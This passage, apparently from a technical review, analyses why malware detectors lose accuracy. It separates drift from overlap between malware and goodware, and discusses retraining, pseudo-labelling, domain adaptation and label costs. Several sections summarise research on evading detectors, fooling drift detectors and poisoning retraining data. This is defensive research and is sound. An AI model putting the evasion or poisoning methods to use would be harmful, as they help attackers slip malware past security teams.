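The fresh model also has to break *TESSERACT*'s condition that training samples be older than test samples. That condition suits a forecast of performance after deployment, but the split is meant to test whether any rule can separate today's malware from today's goodware, and a time gap would bring drift back into the measurement. The fresh error therefore does not predict how well a retrained detector will do next month.

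The performance measure also affects the split between overlap and drift. With a false-positive limit of 1%, the stale and fresh models in the example perform equally after convergence, so the small drift part disappears and the whole loss is due to overlap.

### Studies that use an equivalent measure

The closest equivalent comes from research on language tasks. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) takes an older model's score on some test data and subtracts the score of a fresh model, one trained in the same period as those data. This difference is the drift part of the split, apart from its sign and the choice of score. The study then fits a line to the differences for many training periods to estimate how quickly performance decays. The subtraction removes any fall in the fresh model's score over the years, so the result doesn't measure overlap.

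*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) argues that two common experimental designs measure different things. One tests models trained on data from different periods on a single later test set, which shows whether newer training data help. The other tests one model on each later period, which shows whether its performance deteriorates. The second design gives the total rise in error and the first gives the part due to drift, so a researcher who ran both on the same data could subtract the drift part from the total to find the part due to overlap.

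Research on retraining uses a similar quantity. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines the "staleness cost" of keeping an old model. Its relative version measures how much the old model's loss rises between the data it was trained on and the current data. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes this as approximating a performance gap. The measure can mislead because the old model's loss also rises under convergence. In the worked example, the loss would rise by 26.6 points, but a new model could recover only 2.4 of them.

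For malware, *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) comes close to fully separating drift from overlap. It trained models on successive periods and tested them on later weeks. In some October weeks, models from July and early August detected only 60% to 75% of malware, while models trained in September stayed above 95%. If all the models had the same false-positive rate, drift accounts for at least 20 to 35 points of the older models' losses. Overlap can account for at most 5 points, because the September models were within 5 points of 100%. This malware had drifted without converging much with benign software in the features the models used.

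The same comparison is missing in the cases where convergence seems most plausible, such as SAP on npm packages and the wacatac family in Kalný and colleagues' test. Training and testing a tree within the same two-month window would show how much of the drop for wacatac was due to overlap.

### Which distributions to compare

Researchers can also estimate the overlap without an old model, by comparing samples of current malware and goodware. Drift detectors instead compare old programs with new ones, and the result can be misleading about the overlap. The table shows both comparisons for the worked example, assuming unlimited data. The Wasserstein distance is a form of the optimal-transport distance described earlier, and the kernel for MMD² is exp(−(x − y)²/2).

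| Measure | Before any change | After drift | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current malware and goodware: TV | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Current malware and goodware: Wasserstein distance | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Current malware and goodware: MMD² | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Current malware whose nearest neighbour is benign | 22.5% | 22.5% | 47.1% |
| Old and current malware: TV | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Old and current malware: Wasserstein distance | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |

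Malware moves more than twice as far under drift as under convergence, but drift leaves the classes exactly as separable as before. Using the distance between old and new malware to measure overlap would therefore wrongly show more overlap under drift than under convergence.

### Training a classifier to measure overlap

The most direct method is to train a classifier on half of the current samples and test it on the other half. If it catches 90% of the malware and wrongly flags 4% of the goodware, then by the inequality given earlier, TV is at least 0.86 and the Bayes error is at most 7%. With 1,000 test programs in each class, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to about two percentage points.

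The estimate can be too high if a researcher tries many configurations and reports the one with the best test score, or if the malware and goodware come from different periods.

A weak model causes the opposite error. Suppose half of the malicious programs import only the first of two functions and half import only the second, while half of the benign programs import both and half import neither. Each function then occurs in half of the programs in each class. A model that adds up points for single features can classify at most 75% of the programs correctly, so its error rate would give a Bayes error estimate of at least 25%. A decision tree with two levels of tests makes no mistakes, because the combination of imports separates the classes.

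### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each program the label of the most similar program in the sample. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, its error R is related to the Bayes error R* by

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Solving the right-hand inequality for R* gives a lower limit as well:

R* ≥ [1 − √(1 − 2R)] / 2

In the worked example, R is 22.5% before any change, so the Bayes error must lie between 12.9% and 22.5%. Its true value is 15.9%. After convergence, R is 47.1%, which puts the Bayes error between 37.9% and 47.1%, and its true value is 40.1%. The lower limit is valuable because a trained classifier's error gives only an upper limit.

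The lower limit depends on the nearest neighbour being close, which is rarely true with many features. If programs were spread evenly over the range of every feature, a cube containing 1% of the programs would have to span 63% of each feature's range with ten features, and about 95% with 100. EMBER2024 has 2,568 features, although real programs are far more clustered than this example assumes. When a program's neighbours are distant, their labels are a poor guide to its own. R then rises well above its value for unlimited data, and the formula can give a positive overlap for classes that are fully separate.

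Reducing the features to a few numbers brings the neighbours closer but may erase the difference between the classes. Scaling also matters, because if one feature is the file size in bytes and the others are zeros and ones, file size alone determines which programs are neighbours.

Duplicates push the estimate the other way. If a sample contains several copies of each malicious file, every copy's nearest neighbour is another copy, and the error can be close to zero even if the files lie in the middle of the goodware. Malware collections contain many repackaged files, so researchers should remove near-duplicates or keep each group of them on one side of the split between training and test data. But removing duplicates changes the distribution. If one program makes up 30% of the malware that arrives, a sample with a single copy of it no longer represents M.

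A related measure is the share of malicious programs whose nearest neighbours are mostly benign. Its advantage is that an analyst can look up those neighbours and see whether the malware resembles installers, administration tools or something else. In the worked example, which uses one neighbour, the share rises from 22.5% to 47.1% after convergence. Complete overlap would give 50%.

These values apply only when the sample contains equal numbers from each class. If 99% of the sample were benign, about 84% of the malware would have a benign nearest neighbour even without convergence. A study in which the proportion of goodware grew each year would therefore appear to show convergence even if none had occurred. The neighbour's label can also be misleading when a program is isolated. For example, the first program in a new malware family may be far from all others, and its nearest neighbour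 may be benign only because goodware is more varied. Reporting the distance to the neighbour along with its label would reveal such cases.

### Kernel and Wasserstein distances

MMD and the Wasserstein distance need no classifier, but neither converts directly into an error rate. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the feature's units. If every malicious file has an entropy score of 7.01 and every benign file has a score of 7.00, the distance is only 0.01, yet a single threshold separates the classes perfectly. If 1% of malicious files are extremely large and the rest match benign files in size, the distance in file size can be very large while TV is 0.01.

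MMD depends on the kernel. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, MMD (the square root of the quantity in the table) can be at most twice TV, so a large MMD proves separation. A small MMD does not prove overlap, because a kernel that is too narrow or too wide can also make MMD small. With a narrow kernel and many features, almost every pair of programs has a similarity near zero, whichever classes they belong to. With a very wide kernel, almost every pair has a similarity near one. To track MMD over time, researchers should at least fix the features, scaling and kernel in advance.

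### Wrong labels

All of these estimates depend on labels. If a random share ρ of the labels in each class is wrong and the classes are the same size, the measured distance is

measured TV = (1 − 2ρ) × true TV

If 5% of labels were wrong, two completely separate classes would have a measured TV of 0.90, and the best classifier would appear to make 5% errors. A constant label error rate would affect every date equally, but the newest samples often have the least reliable labels because antivirus companies have had less time to examine them. The classes may then seem to converge in the latest months.

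Label errors that depend on a program's appearance are more dangerous because they can hide convergence altogether. Suppose 20% of malware comes to look exactly like goodware, and the antivirus products that supply the labels miss all of it. The dataset will list those programs as benign, leaving only malware that still looks malicious in the malicious class, so every estimator will find the classes well separated. Only labels from another source, such as incident investigations or recorded behaviour, could reveal the problem.

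### Attacks that also target the drift detector

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) observed that most drift detectors are open to manipulation because they treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, even though attackers respond to that classifier. Several later experiments measured how much attackers can manipulate the detectors.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, trained a neural network on BODMAS, and it classified over 95% of samples correctly. They then altered the feature vectors of malware so that the network would label them benign. Some versions of the attack also penalized distance from the original malware. They did not build working programs with the altered vectors, so the experiment covers only the feature space.

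To look for signs of drift, the researchers compared the network's scores for the original malware with its scores for the altered malware. They used four distances: Jensen–Shannon divergence, Hellinger distance, Wasserstein distance and MMD. They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of scores in each bin. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

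When the alterations were very small, between 3% and 4% of the malware passed as benign and nearly all the drift signals were weak. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.021 without a penalty and 0.012 with a penalty on Euclidean distance. A penalty on MMD instead raised the divergence to as much as 0.11, and only the versions with this penalty triggered an alarm.

The weak signals are less impressive because the alterations made the network miss almost no additional malware. The KS statistic can't be smaller than the change in the share of malware that the network classifies as benign. In one version, that share was 3.08% after the alterations, and the KS statistic was 0.0038. If both figures describe the same samples, the alterations raised the share by at most 0.38 percentage points, so the network already missed at least 2.7% of the malware before the alterations.

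Larger alterations were much more effective but also easier to notice. All results below use the same limit on how far each feature could change.

| Penalty on the alterations | Malware classified as benign | Average PSI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 52.7% | 0.38 |
| MMD | 58.5% | 0.30 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.1% | 0.08 |

In the runs that Acharya and Zhang tabulate, PSI exceeded 0.25 whenever more than a fifth of the malware passed as benign. The MMD penalty also looks better for the attacker here than in the first test, with more evasion and less drift than the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Their conclusion that the MMD penalty makes attacks more detectable holds only for the small alterations.

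An operator would find these signals harder to use, because the comparison involves only malware that somebody has already identified. In a stream where 1% of files are malicious, even the 72% result would change the share of files the network flags by only about 0.7 percentage points. The experiment also can't establish whether the classes converged, because it measures change within the malicious class and doesn't compare altered malware with goodware or train a fresh model.

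### Why larger changes can backfire

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested a classifier together with a drift detector, either CADE or Transcendent. They trained the models on earlier samples from BODMAS and AndroZoo, and each detector then ranked the programs from a later month by how much they had drifted. Analysts would then examine the top 500, which is about 8% of that month's BODMAS files and 12% of its AndroZoo files. They counted an altered malicious program as a success only if the classifier labeled it benign and its drift score would have kept it out of the top 500.

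The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and could increase feature values but not reduce them. For BODMAS, only 17 of the 2,381 features could change without risk of breaking the file. Even so, the classifier alone failed on about 78% of altered BODMAS malware with the smallest changes and on 96% to 100% with the largest. On AndroZoo, its failure rate rose from about 72% to between 95% and 99%.

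Once CADE was added, larger changes made success less likely beyond a certain point. CADE measures how far a program is from the centre of each class in the compressed space of its autoencoder. Large changes created combinations of features unlike any in the training data, so the autoencoder placed the programs far from the benign centre. CADE therefore ranked them as drifting, even though the classifier's confidence that they were benign was at its highest.

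Transcendent gave different results because it used distance from the boundary between the classes, which has the weakness noted earlier for malware far out on the benign side. Large changes therefore helped attacks against Transcendent in cases where they hurt attacks against CADE. Attacks also succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's internal features than when it used the autoencoder's, because only the autoencoder's training had pushed the two classes apart.

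CADE's response to the altered malware suggests that much of it had not converged with goodware, so a newly trained classifier might have caught it. Yang and colleagues also applied the same change to every malicious program, and a classifier might learn to recognise that change. They did not train a new classifier on the altered programs with correct labels, so it is unknown how much of the failure came from drift and how much from overlap.

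They also studied poisoning, in which an attacker places misleading examples in the data used for retraining. The examples were correctly labeled benign programs containing a chosen pattern, so that the new model would associate the pattern with goodware. Adding more of these examples made the classifier slightly easier to fool. In one BODMAS setting, its failure rate rose from 87.1% with 100 poisoned samples to 91.3% with 1,000.

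In the same setting, the drift detector could instead place the attacker's malware farther from the benign centre. With an autoencoder that compressed each program to eight numbers, the average distance doubled from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to reconstruct every poisoned sample, and there isn't enough room near the benign centre to keep them all distinct. With 128 numbers, the distance barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.59. Adding poisoned samples can therefore undermine the attack, but this depends on how many numbers the autoencoder uses.

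### Streams that drift without an alarm

A drift detector can miss some changes because of the periods it compares. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, analysed detectors that compare the average distribution in two windows of time. If the data alternate between two distributions and every window contains the same mixture of them, the averages are equal and the detector finds no drift, even with a better statistical distance.

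They built such streams from synthetic data, with 1,000 samples in each, and ran an MMD test along them. Because the streams contained drift, the test should have given a p-value near zero. On one periodic stream, they ran a detector with two sliding windows of 100 samples 500 times, and the smallest p-value in each run was between 0.27 and 0.39 for the middle 80% of runs. A detector with a fixed reference window of 100 samples also missed the drift, but lengthening that window to 150 samples produced a p-value of 0.00. The experiments matched the theory in every case but one.

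The same effect can be useful. In measurements of water pressure, Hinder and colleagues used one-week windows to cancel out ordinary weekly cycles, and the detector then mainly found a leak. With one-day windows, it reacted to weekends. Neither dataset contains malware, and malware authors would need unusual control over the stream to reproduce the constructed patterns. Still, the result shows that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of stability, and that combining detectors with different windows can catch some drift that a single detector would miss.

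Tests that examine one feature at a time also miss changes in the correlation between features. In the earlier example of two imported functions, malware could switch from importing exactly one of them to importing both or neither. This would make it identical to the goodware, but each function would still occur in half of all malware, so a separate test on each would find no change.

### False drift from poisoned data

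An attacker can also make it look as if there is drift when the real programs have not changed. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish between scattered false examples and groups that form a coherent false concept. Scattered examples shouldn't set off an alarm, but they can slow a model's adaptation to real drift. A coherent group can cause a false alarm and make the model adapt to data that the attacker invented. Checking the false examples takes analysts' time even when they recognise them as false.

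Korycki and Krawczyk ran their experiments on 12 data streams, half of them artificial, from several fields. For scattered poisoning, they gave wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the samples. For coherent poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. At 5% and 10% wrong labels, classifiers that relied on existing drift detectors lost some accuracy but remained usable. At higher rates, these detectors began to fail. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector, a neural network that limits the influence of suspicious samples, was more robust.

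Wrong labels at these rates would also distort the split between drift and overlap. If 25% of the labels in each class were wrong, two classes with no overlap would have a measured TV of 0.5, and the best model would appear to misclassify a quarter of all programs. If only the training data had wrong labels, a fresh model might learn a poor rule, and its extra errors would again count as overlap. An operator could conclude that retraining was pointless when the data needed cleaning.

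## What retraining restores and what it cannot

Operators usually retrain a detector when it loses accuracy. Retraining can remove errors caused by drift, but it cannot remove those caused by overlap between classes unless the features also change. Its value therefore depends on which kind of error is more common and on whether operators can get correct labels in time.

### The argument and its premises

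The argument that retraining has a limit is short:

1. Retraining picks a new rule but keeps the same features.
2. At a false-positive rate of α, no rule on those features can detect more than α + TV of the malware.
3. Malicious and benign code overlap heavily in those features, so TV is low.
4. Retraining therefore cannot restore a high detection rate at a tolerable false-positive rate.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between malware and goodware has fallen to 0.5. To catch 90% of malware, a detector would have to flag at least 40% of goodware. If the operator allowed only 1% false positives, the detector could catch at most 51% of malware, however often the operator retrained it.

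Most detectors, but not all, keep the same features when they are retrained. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues built a dynamic detector whose features include the names of files and processes that appeared in at least five training samples. If developers rebuilt that list when they retrained, they would change the feature mapping φ as well as the rule. Neural networks also learn internal features, which retraining can replace, but they still can't recover anything missing from their input. For example, in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues replace every text string in a program with the same placeholder before their network reads it. Two programs that differ only in a web address stored as text would give the network identical input, so retraining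 could not help it tell them apart.

The bound on detection is a theorem, so no learning method can exceed it. But a retrained model that performs poorly may be far below the bound, in which case better training would help.

The weakest premise is that the classes overlap heavily, because it is a factual claim about particular features at a particular time. The clearest support comes from HideNoSeek, whose disguised scripts defeated even a retrained classifier, but researchers built those scripts for the test. Real malware has sometimes given the opposite result. In the October weeks described earlier, recently trained models still detected over 95% of it. Retraining on real malware therefore gives useful evidence about overlap. If a retrained model catches far more malware without raising more false alarms, the old model's extra errors came from drift.

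### Choosing which programs to label

Developers can retrain a model from scratch on all the data they have (a cold start) or continue training the existing model on new samples (a warm start, or fine-tuning). Fine-tuned models may lose what they learned about older malware (catastrophic forgetting). Both methods need labels for the new samples, and active learning tries to reduce how many are needed.

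In the simplest form of active learning, the model scores a month's programs and analysts label the ones with the least certain scores. Developers add these to the training set and retrain the model. Alam and colleagues tested this with XGBoost on two collections of Android apps, which they call Drebin and APIGraph after the feature sets used. Analysts could label 50 apps a month.

On Drebin, a model that was never retrained missed 65.6% of the malware. Retraining with labels for 50 randomly chosen apps a month reduced that to 47.7%, and choosing the 50 apps the model was least certain about reduced it to 29.0%. The false-positive rate also fell, from 0.66% to 0.57% with random selection and 0.14% with uncertainty selection. Lowering the threshold alone would have raised false positives, so the retrained model must have found a better rule on the same features. With uncertainty selection,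 the detection rate exceeded the false-positive rate by about 71 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) between malware and benign apps on those features averaged at least 0.71 over the test period. Overlap between the two classes therefore can't have caused most of the old model's errors.

The Drebin test is a favourable case for a budget of 50 labels because it has only about 46 malicious apps a month. APIGraph has about 210, but the method still reduced the share of missed malware from 42.7% without retraining to 15.8%. Choosing the apps to label at random reduced it to 24.2%.

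Choosing the most uncertain programs to label works badly when the model is confidently wrong. In the worked example, the model is 99.8% certain that malware that drifts to a score of −2 is benign, so analysts would never see it, although a few labels there would let a new model catch it. Choosing uncertain programs also wastes labels under convergence. After the malware moves to N(0.5, 1), about 59% of the programs near the old threshold are malicious and 41% are benign. More labels would confirm that mixture but would not help the model separate the two classes.

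### Training on the model's own labels

A model can also retrain without analysts by treating its confident predictions as if they were correct labels, known as pseudo-labels. The danger is self-poisoning, in which the model learns from its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. ADAPT, the system of Alam and colleagues, tries to limit this in a monthly cycle:

1. The current model scores the month's unlabelled programs and assigns pseudo-labels to those that pass a confidence threshold, which differs for malware and goodware.
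2. ADAPT makes altered copies of the training samples by swapping in feature values from other samples of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current model still gives it the original label.
3. It blends random pairs of samples and their labels, a technique called mixup, which makes the model less overconfident.
4. It retrains the model on the original labelled data, the pseudo-labelled programs and the samples from the previous two steps.

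The thresholds adjust to the model's confidence. If τ is the starting threshold for a class and μ is the average confidence of this month's predictions for that class, then

new threshold = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

where λ is between 0 and 1. For XGBoost on APIGraph, the starting thresholds were 0.97 for goodware and 0.70 for malware. If the month's malware predictions had an average confidence of 0.80 and λ were 0.5, the malware threshold would rise to 0.75.

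The goodware threshold is higher because some malware resembles goodware, and labelling that malware benign would teach the model to miss it. The lower malware threshold allows retraining on drifted programs that the model classifies as malware with less confidence. This mislabels more goodware as malware, and on APIGraph the problem worsened after about four years.

The table gives the share of malware that XGBoost missed on each of their five datasets, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The middle column shows the results after retraining on correct labels instead of pseudo-labels.

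| Dataset | Never retrained | Retrained on correct labels | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 65.6% (0.66%) | 41.2% (0.52%) | 56.6% (0.24%) |
| APIGraph (Android) | 42.7% (0.97%) | 17.6% (0.67%) | 22.2% (2.26%) |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 1.2% (0.30%) | 0.6% (0.21%) | 0.6% (0.24%) |
| EMBER (Windows) | 11.4% (3.58%) | 10.1% (3.46%) | 8.7% (4.45%) |
| PDF files | 3.2% (0.14%) | 1.0% (0.09%) | 2.0% (0.10%) |

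The large gains on the Android datasets point to drift. On EMBER, even correct labels barely helped, which could mean that much of the remaining error is overlap. But the first model had only one month of training data, and its settings came from BODMAS, so poor training may explain some of that error. Another EMBER test, in which the model also classified malware by family, is evidence against heavy overlap. The model classified only 9.8% of samples from each month's five most common unfamiliar families as benign. It classified the rest as malware, though usually in the wrong family.

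Retraining can improve on the results for correct labels. On Drebin, the model retrained with correct labels missed 41.2% of malware, while the active learner missed 29.0% with 50 labels a month and raised fewer false alarms. This may be because the active learner keeps its labels from every month, whereas ADAPT's cycle adds only the current month's programs to the original data. Combining ADAPT with active learning gave the lowest miss rates on both Android datasets, 27.8% and 9.55%.

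ADAPT also needs labels for tuning, beyond any used in its monthly cycle. Alam and colleagues chose its thresholds and other settings by testing 200 random combinations on labelled validation data, which covered six months for each Android dataset.

Other self-training methods can fail badly. An adaptive random forest trained on its own predictions ended up flagging 91.8% of the goodware in EMBER as malware. On the PDF files, the same method missed 80% of the malware.

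The worked example helps explain these failures. Suppose the old model assigns pseudo-labels with fixed thresholds of 0.97 and 0.70, and the two classes are equally common. Before any change, about 1% of its benign labels and 10% of its malicious labels are wrong. After convergence, those shares rise to about 32% and 30%. If the malware instead jumps to −2, about 80% of the benign labels and nearly all the malicious ones are wrong, even though a model retrained on correct labels would recover completely. Pseudo-labelling therefore depends on gradual change, which Alam and colleagues assume, and its failure is not evidence of convergence.

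### Learning features that last

Domain adaptation uses a large set of old labelled programs to help a classifier learn from a small set of new ones. AdvDA, the method in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, is designed to find patterns that hold in both periods. Its motivating example is a model trained on packed malware that consists mostly of instructions for reserving storage space. The model may learn to treat those instructions as a sign of malware, and then miss new malware that lacks them and flag harmless packed programs.

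AdvDA has three neural networks. A generator turns each program into a list of internal features, a classifier uses these to label the program malicious or benign, and a discriminator uses them to guess whether the program is old or new. The generator and classifier train to reduce

error on old programs + λ₁ × error on new labelled programs + λ₂ × the discriminator's success

The discriminator learns to tell old programs from new ones by their internal features, while the generator learns to produce features that make this harder. If the generator succeeds, old and new programs have similar features, so a rule that works on the old ones is more likely to work on the new ones.

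Li and colleagues trained AdvDA on Windows malware from March to May 2024. They updated it with labelled samples from July and tested it on August's malware, then updated it again and tested it on September's. On average, AdvDA matched the accuracy of a fully supervised model while using a fifth of the labels. They also report that cold-start and warm-start retraining did worse than AdvDA when new labels were scarce.

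AdvDA computes its internal features from the original ones, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase the distance between malware and goodware, and may reduce that distance. If only new malware uses a certain system function, that function helps the discriminator distinguish new programs from old ones, so adversarial training favours a generator that suppresses it. Training also penalises errors on new labelled programs, which favours keeping the function, but a small sample may contain few examples of it.

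A later test of AdvDA doesn't separate drift from other causes of the remaining error. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) updated AdvDA each month with 500 labelled programs and tested it on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024. In each of those months, between 35% and 50% of the malware families were new compared with the month before. AdvDA detected about 70% of the malware, averaged over false-positive limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The malware it missed may have drifted within the month, overlapped with goodware or been too varied to learn from 500 examples. The test also can't measure whether goodware came to resemble malware, because the benign files had no collection dates and the researchers assumed that goodware did not change.

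### When retraining makes a detector worse

*Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection Under Concept Drift* (Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining improved malware detection only marginally and made the detectors worse at recognising goodware. Overlap between malware and goodware would produce this pattern, since a detector could then catch more malware only by flagging more goodware. The pattern would also appear if retraining made the model flag files more readily, for instance because the training data contained a larger share of malware. Separating these explanations would require comparing the detectors before and after retraining at the same false-positive rate.

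The choice of training data matters too. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) divided KronoDroid's apps by year and tested seven kinds of classifier. Same-year tests used different apps from one year for training and testing. Cross-year tests trained the models on one year and tested them on later years without an update. Cumulative tests retrained them on all the years up to a given date. One control cut the cumulative data to roughly the size of a single year's, and another used only the latest three years. The table gives average accuracy on unaltered apps.

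| Training data | Emulator, static | Emulator, dynamic | Device, static | Device, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, no update | 80.7% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 78.2% |
| All years so far | 82.7% | 60.5% | 87.4% | 69.3% |
| All years, reduced in size | 80.5% | 53.9% | 86.5% | 65.1% |
| Latest three years | 80.7% | 63.4% | 86.0% | 68.8% |

Cumulative retraining helped slightly with static features, but with dynamic features it lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points, despite using about seven to eleven times as much data. One possible reason is that the same behavior can have different labels in old and new programs. Suppose a pattern of system calls occurred only in malware in 2012 and only in goodware in 2018. The classes were separate in both years, but in the combined data the pattern has both labels, so retraining on the whole history can create an overlap that current programs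 don't have.

That can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the latest three years also did worse than no update. The averages may also cover different combinations of years, since the reduced training sets for the emulator averaged 3,668 apps, while the single-year sets they were supposed to match averaged 2,220. KronoDroid's changing mix of malware and goodware would also affect the averages.

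The study also altered the apps' feature vectors to cause misclassification, without building working apps. With static features, cumulative retraining raised accuracy on the altered vectors from 49.8% to 56.3% on the emulator and from 59.6% to 61.5% on the device. Yet after retraining, the attack reversed 25.6% of the correct predictions on the emulator, up from 22.2%. These averages probably don't describe the same set of tests, because a model that is right 80.7% of the time and loses 22.2% of its correct predictions should still be right about 63% of the time, not 49.8%.

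The study measured decay by comparing each model's later results with its results from the training year. Separating drift from overlap would require comparing those later results with the results of a model trained in the test year. The study's same-year tests used such models, so this comparison should be possible.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers alter malware to evade the detector and then train it on the altered samples with correct labels. This can help only where the alterations exploited an error in the model and did not make the malware overlap with goodware.

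Bettaieb and colleagues tested this on Windows programs with a tool that alters malicious files. Before retraining, 99.1% of the altered test files evaded a detector based on EMBER's static features. The researchers added altered malware to the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which caught 99.9% of the altered test files that had evaded the old one. The new model was still 99.6% accurate on the original test files, so the altered malware had not converged with the goodware in that set, and the old model had missed it because it had learned a poor rule.

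The new model did much worse on programs from other sources. The researchers tested both models on 804 malicious and 804 benign files from websites that contributed nothing to the training data. The old model classified 76.4% of them correctly and the new one 53.2%. The new model also caught 10.6% of the altered malware from those sources. If it never flagged a benign file, it caught about 6% of the unaltered malware. Overlap can't explain the drop, because the old model used the same features and did better on the same files.

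Bettaieb and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in which training against one kind of change makes a model less able to handle others. A model based on graphs of the program's structure did not have this problem, and its accuracy on the outside files rose from 76.2% to 79.5%. This is weak evidence that graph features resist attack, because the tool targeted the EMBER features and hardly affected the graphs. The added malware also made the training data about two-thirds malicious, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

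Li and colleagues tested AdvDA against two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes small changes across the whole input, which in their version of AdvDA is an image of the program file. It requires full knowledge of the model, and the altered images need not correspond to working programs. MalGuise alters the program file without changing what the program does, and it uses only the detector's score. The researchers measured success only on malware that every version of the detector had caught before the attack.

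The table compares several kinds of adversarial training. PGD training altered both the old and the new samples. The last column gives the hours needed for each monthly update.

| Adversarial training | Success of large PGD changes | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small PGD changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
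| Large PGD changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on new samples | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new samples | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on new samples altered by MalGuise cut that attack's success by more than half, with almost no loss of ordinary detection at the same false-positive limits. Most of the successful attacks had therefore exploited errors that a better rule could avoid. Altering the old samples as well added little protection and reduced ordinary detection to 31%. Li and colleagues think this is because the changes were specific to individual files, so the altered old samples no longer represented either ordinary malware or the new month's malware.

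Neither defence worked reliably against the other attack. Li and colleagues suggest combining two models and flagging any file that either one flags. This could catch malware that one model misses, but it would add false positives. If both models use the same features, the combined detector is also a rule on those features, so the bound of α + TV still applies.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered code in a related task. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, trained a language model to find security vulnerabilities, which are exploitable mistakes in otherwise legitimate code. They rewrote code samples without changing their meaning, kept the versions that changed the model's prediction, and trained the model on those. Its average F1 score on unaltered code fell from 0.569 to 0.423.

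Their alternative uses concepts that a person can name. Small classifiers use the model's internal features to predict five properties of the code, such as whether it checks that data fit in the memory set aside for them. A logical rule connects these properties to the verdict. For example, code that performs a memory operation without such a check should count as vulnerable. Training on rewritten samples that changed whether the model's predictions satisfied the rule gave an F1 score of 0.587.

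These differences are uncertain. The standard deviation across five runs of ordinary adversarial training was 0.167, larger than the average drop of 0.146. The concept-based method's gain over the original model was only 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The code experiment measured accuracy only on unaltered code. In the researchers' image experiments, the concept-based method usually protected less against PGD attacks than training on PGD attacks did.

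The idea may be harder to apply to malware. A missing memory check can make code vulnerable whatever its author intended, but reading files and sending them to a server is malicious only in some circumstances. A rule that ignores those circumstances would also flag backup software.

### The cost and delay of labels

Even when retraining could restore detection, labeling may take too much analyst time or finish too late. Raff and Nicholas cite a figure of ten hours per file. At that rate, 50 labels a month would take 500 hours, or about three full-time analysts, and producing AdvDA's 500 labels in a month would take about thirty. These are upper estimates, because deciding whether a file is malicious is quicker than fully describing what it does. Still, Abusnaina and colleagues cite 1.5 million new malware samples a day, so 500 labels would cover only about one in 90,000 of a month's samples.

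Cheaper labels from antivirus products take time to become reliable. Joyce and colleagues use a 30-day wait for benign files, so a model trained this way learns from benign files that are at least a month old. A fast-changing malware family may have changed again before the new model is ready. Alam and colleagues recommend using pseudo-labels until correct labels are available. They measured the benefit with a score that adds up missed malware over time, and XGBoost with ADAPT had the best score on four of their five datasets.

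Antivirus labels can also cause a slower kind of self-poisoning. Malware that every labelling product misses enters the training data as goodware. If those products include the company's own detector and competitors' similar ones, each round of retraining reinforces the mistake. Labels from investigations of real intrusions would stop this reinforcement, but they exist only for attacks that somebody has noticed.

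Attackers can also exploit automatic labelling by submitting files designed to receive the wrong label. Alam and colleagues did not test ADAPT against such poisoning and describe defences against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

### Attackers respond to each update

Malware authors can test a retrained detector and change their code again. The AdvDA experiments suggest that a narrow defence can quickly become inadequate. After training on small PGD changes, the detector missed only 3.2% of malware with changes of that size, but 75.9% when the changes were four times as large.

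Suppose an operator deploys a new model every 30 days, and malware authors need five days to find a version the model misses. That version works for the remaining 25 days, or 83% of the time. If the operator retrains every ten days, malware evades the model only half the time, but analysts must supply labels three times as often. The operator gains most when finding a new version takes a long time, so retraining can be worthwhile even if it never produces a lasting solution.

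Evasion also takes effort from attackers, though computing time may be the smallest part of it. Li and colleagues needed 17.66 hours on 30 parallel workers to run MalGuise on their older training malware, and they consider a much larger search impractical for a real attacker. But if the run covered all of the roughly 3,060 files at three detection thresholds, each attempt took only about three and a half minutes of one worker's time, which is little for an attacker who needs a single working file.

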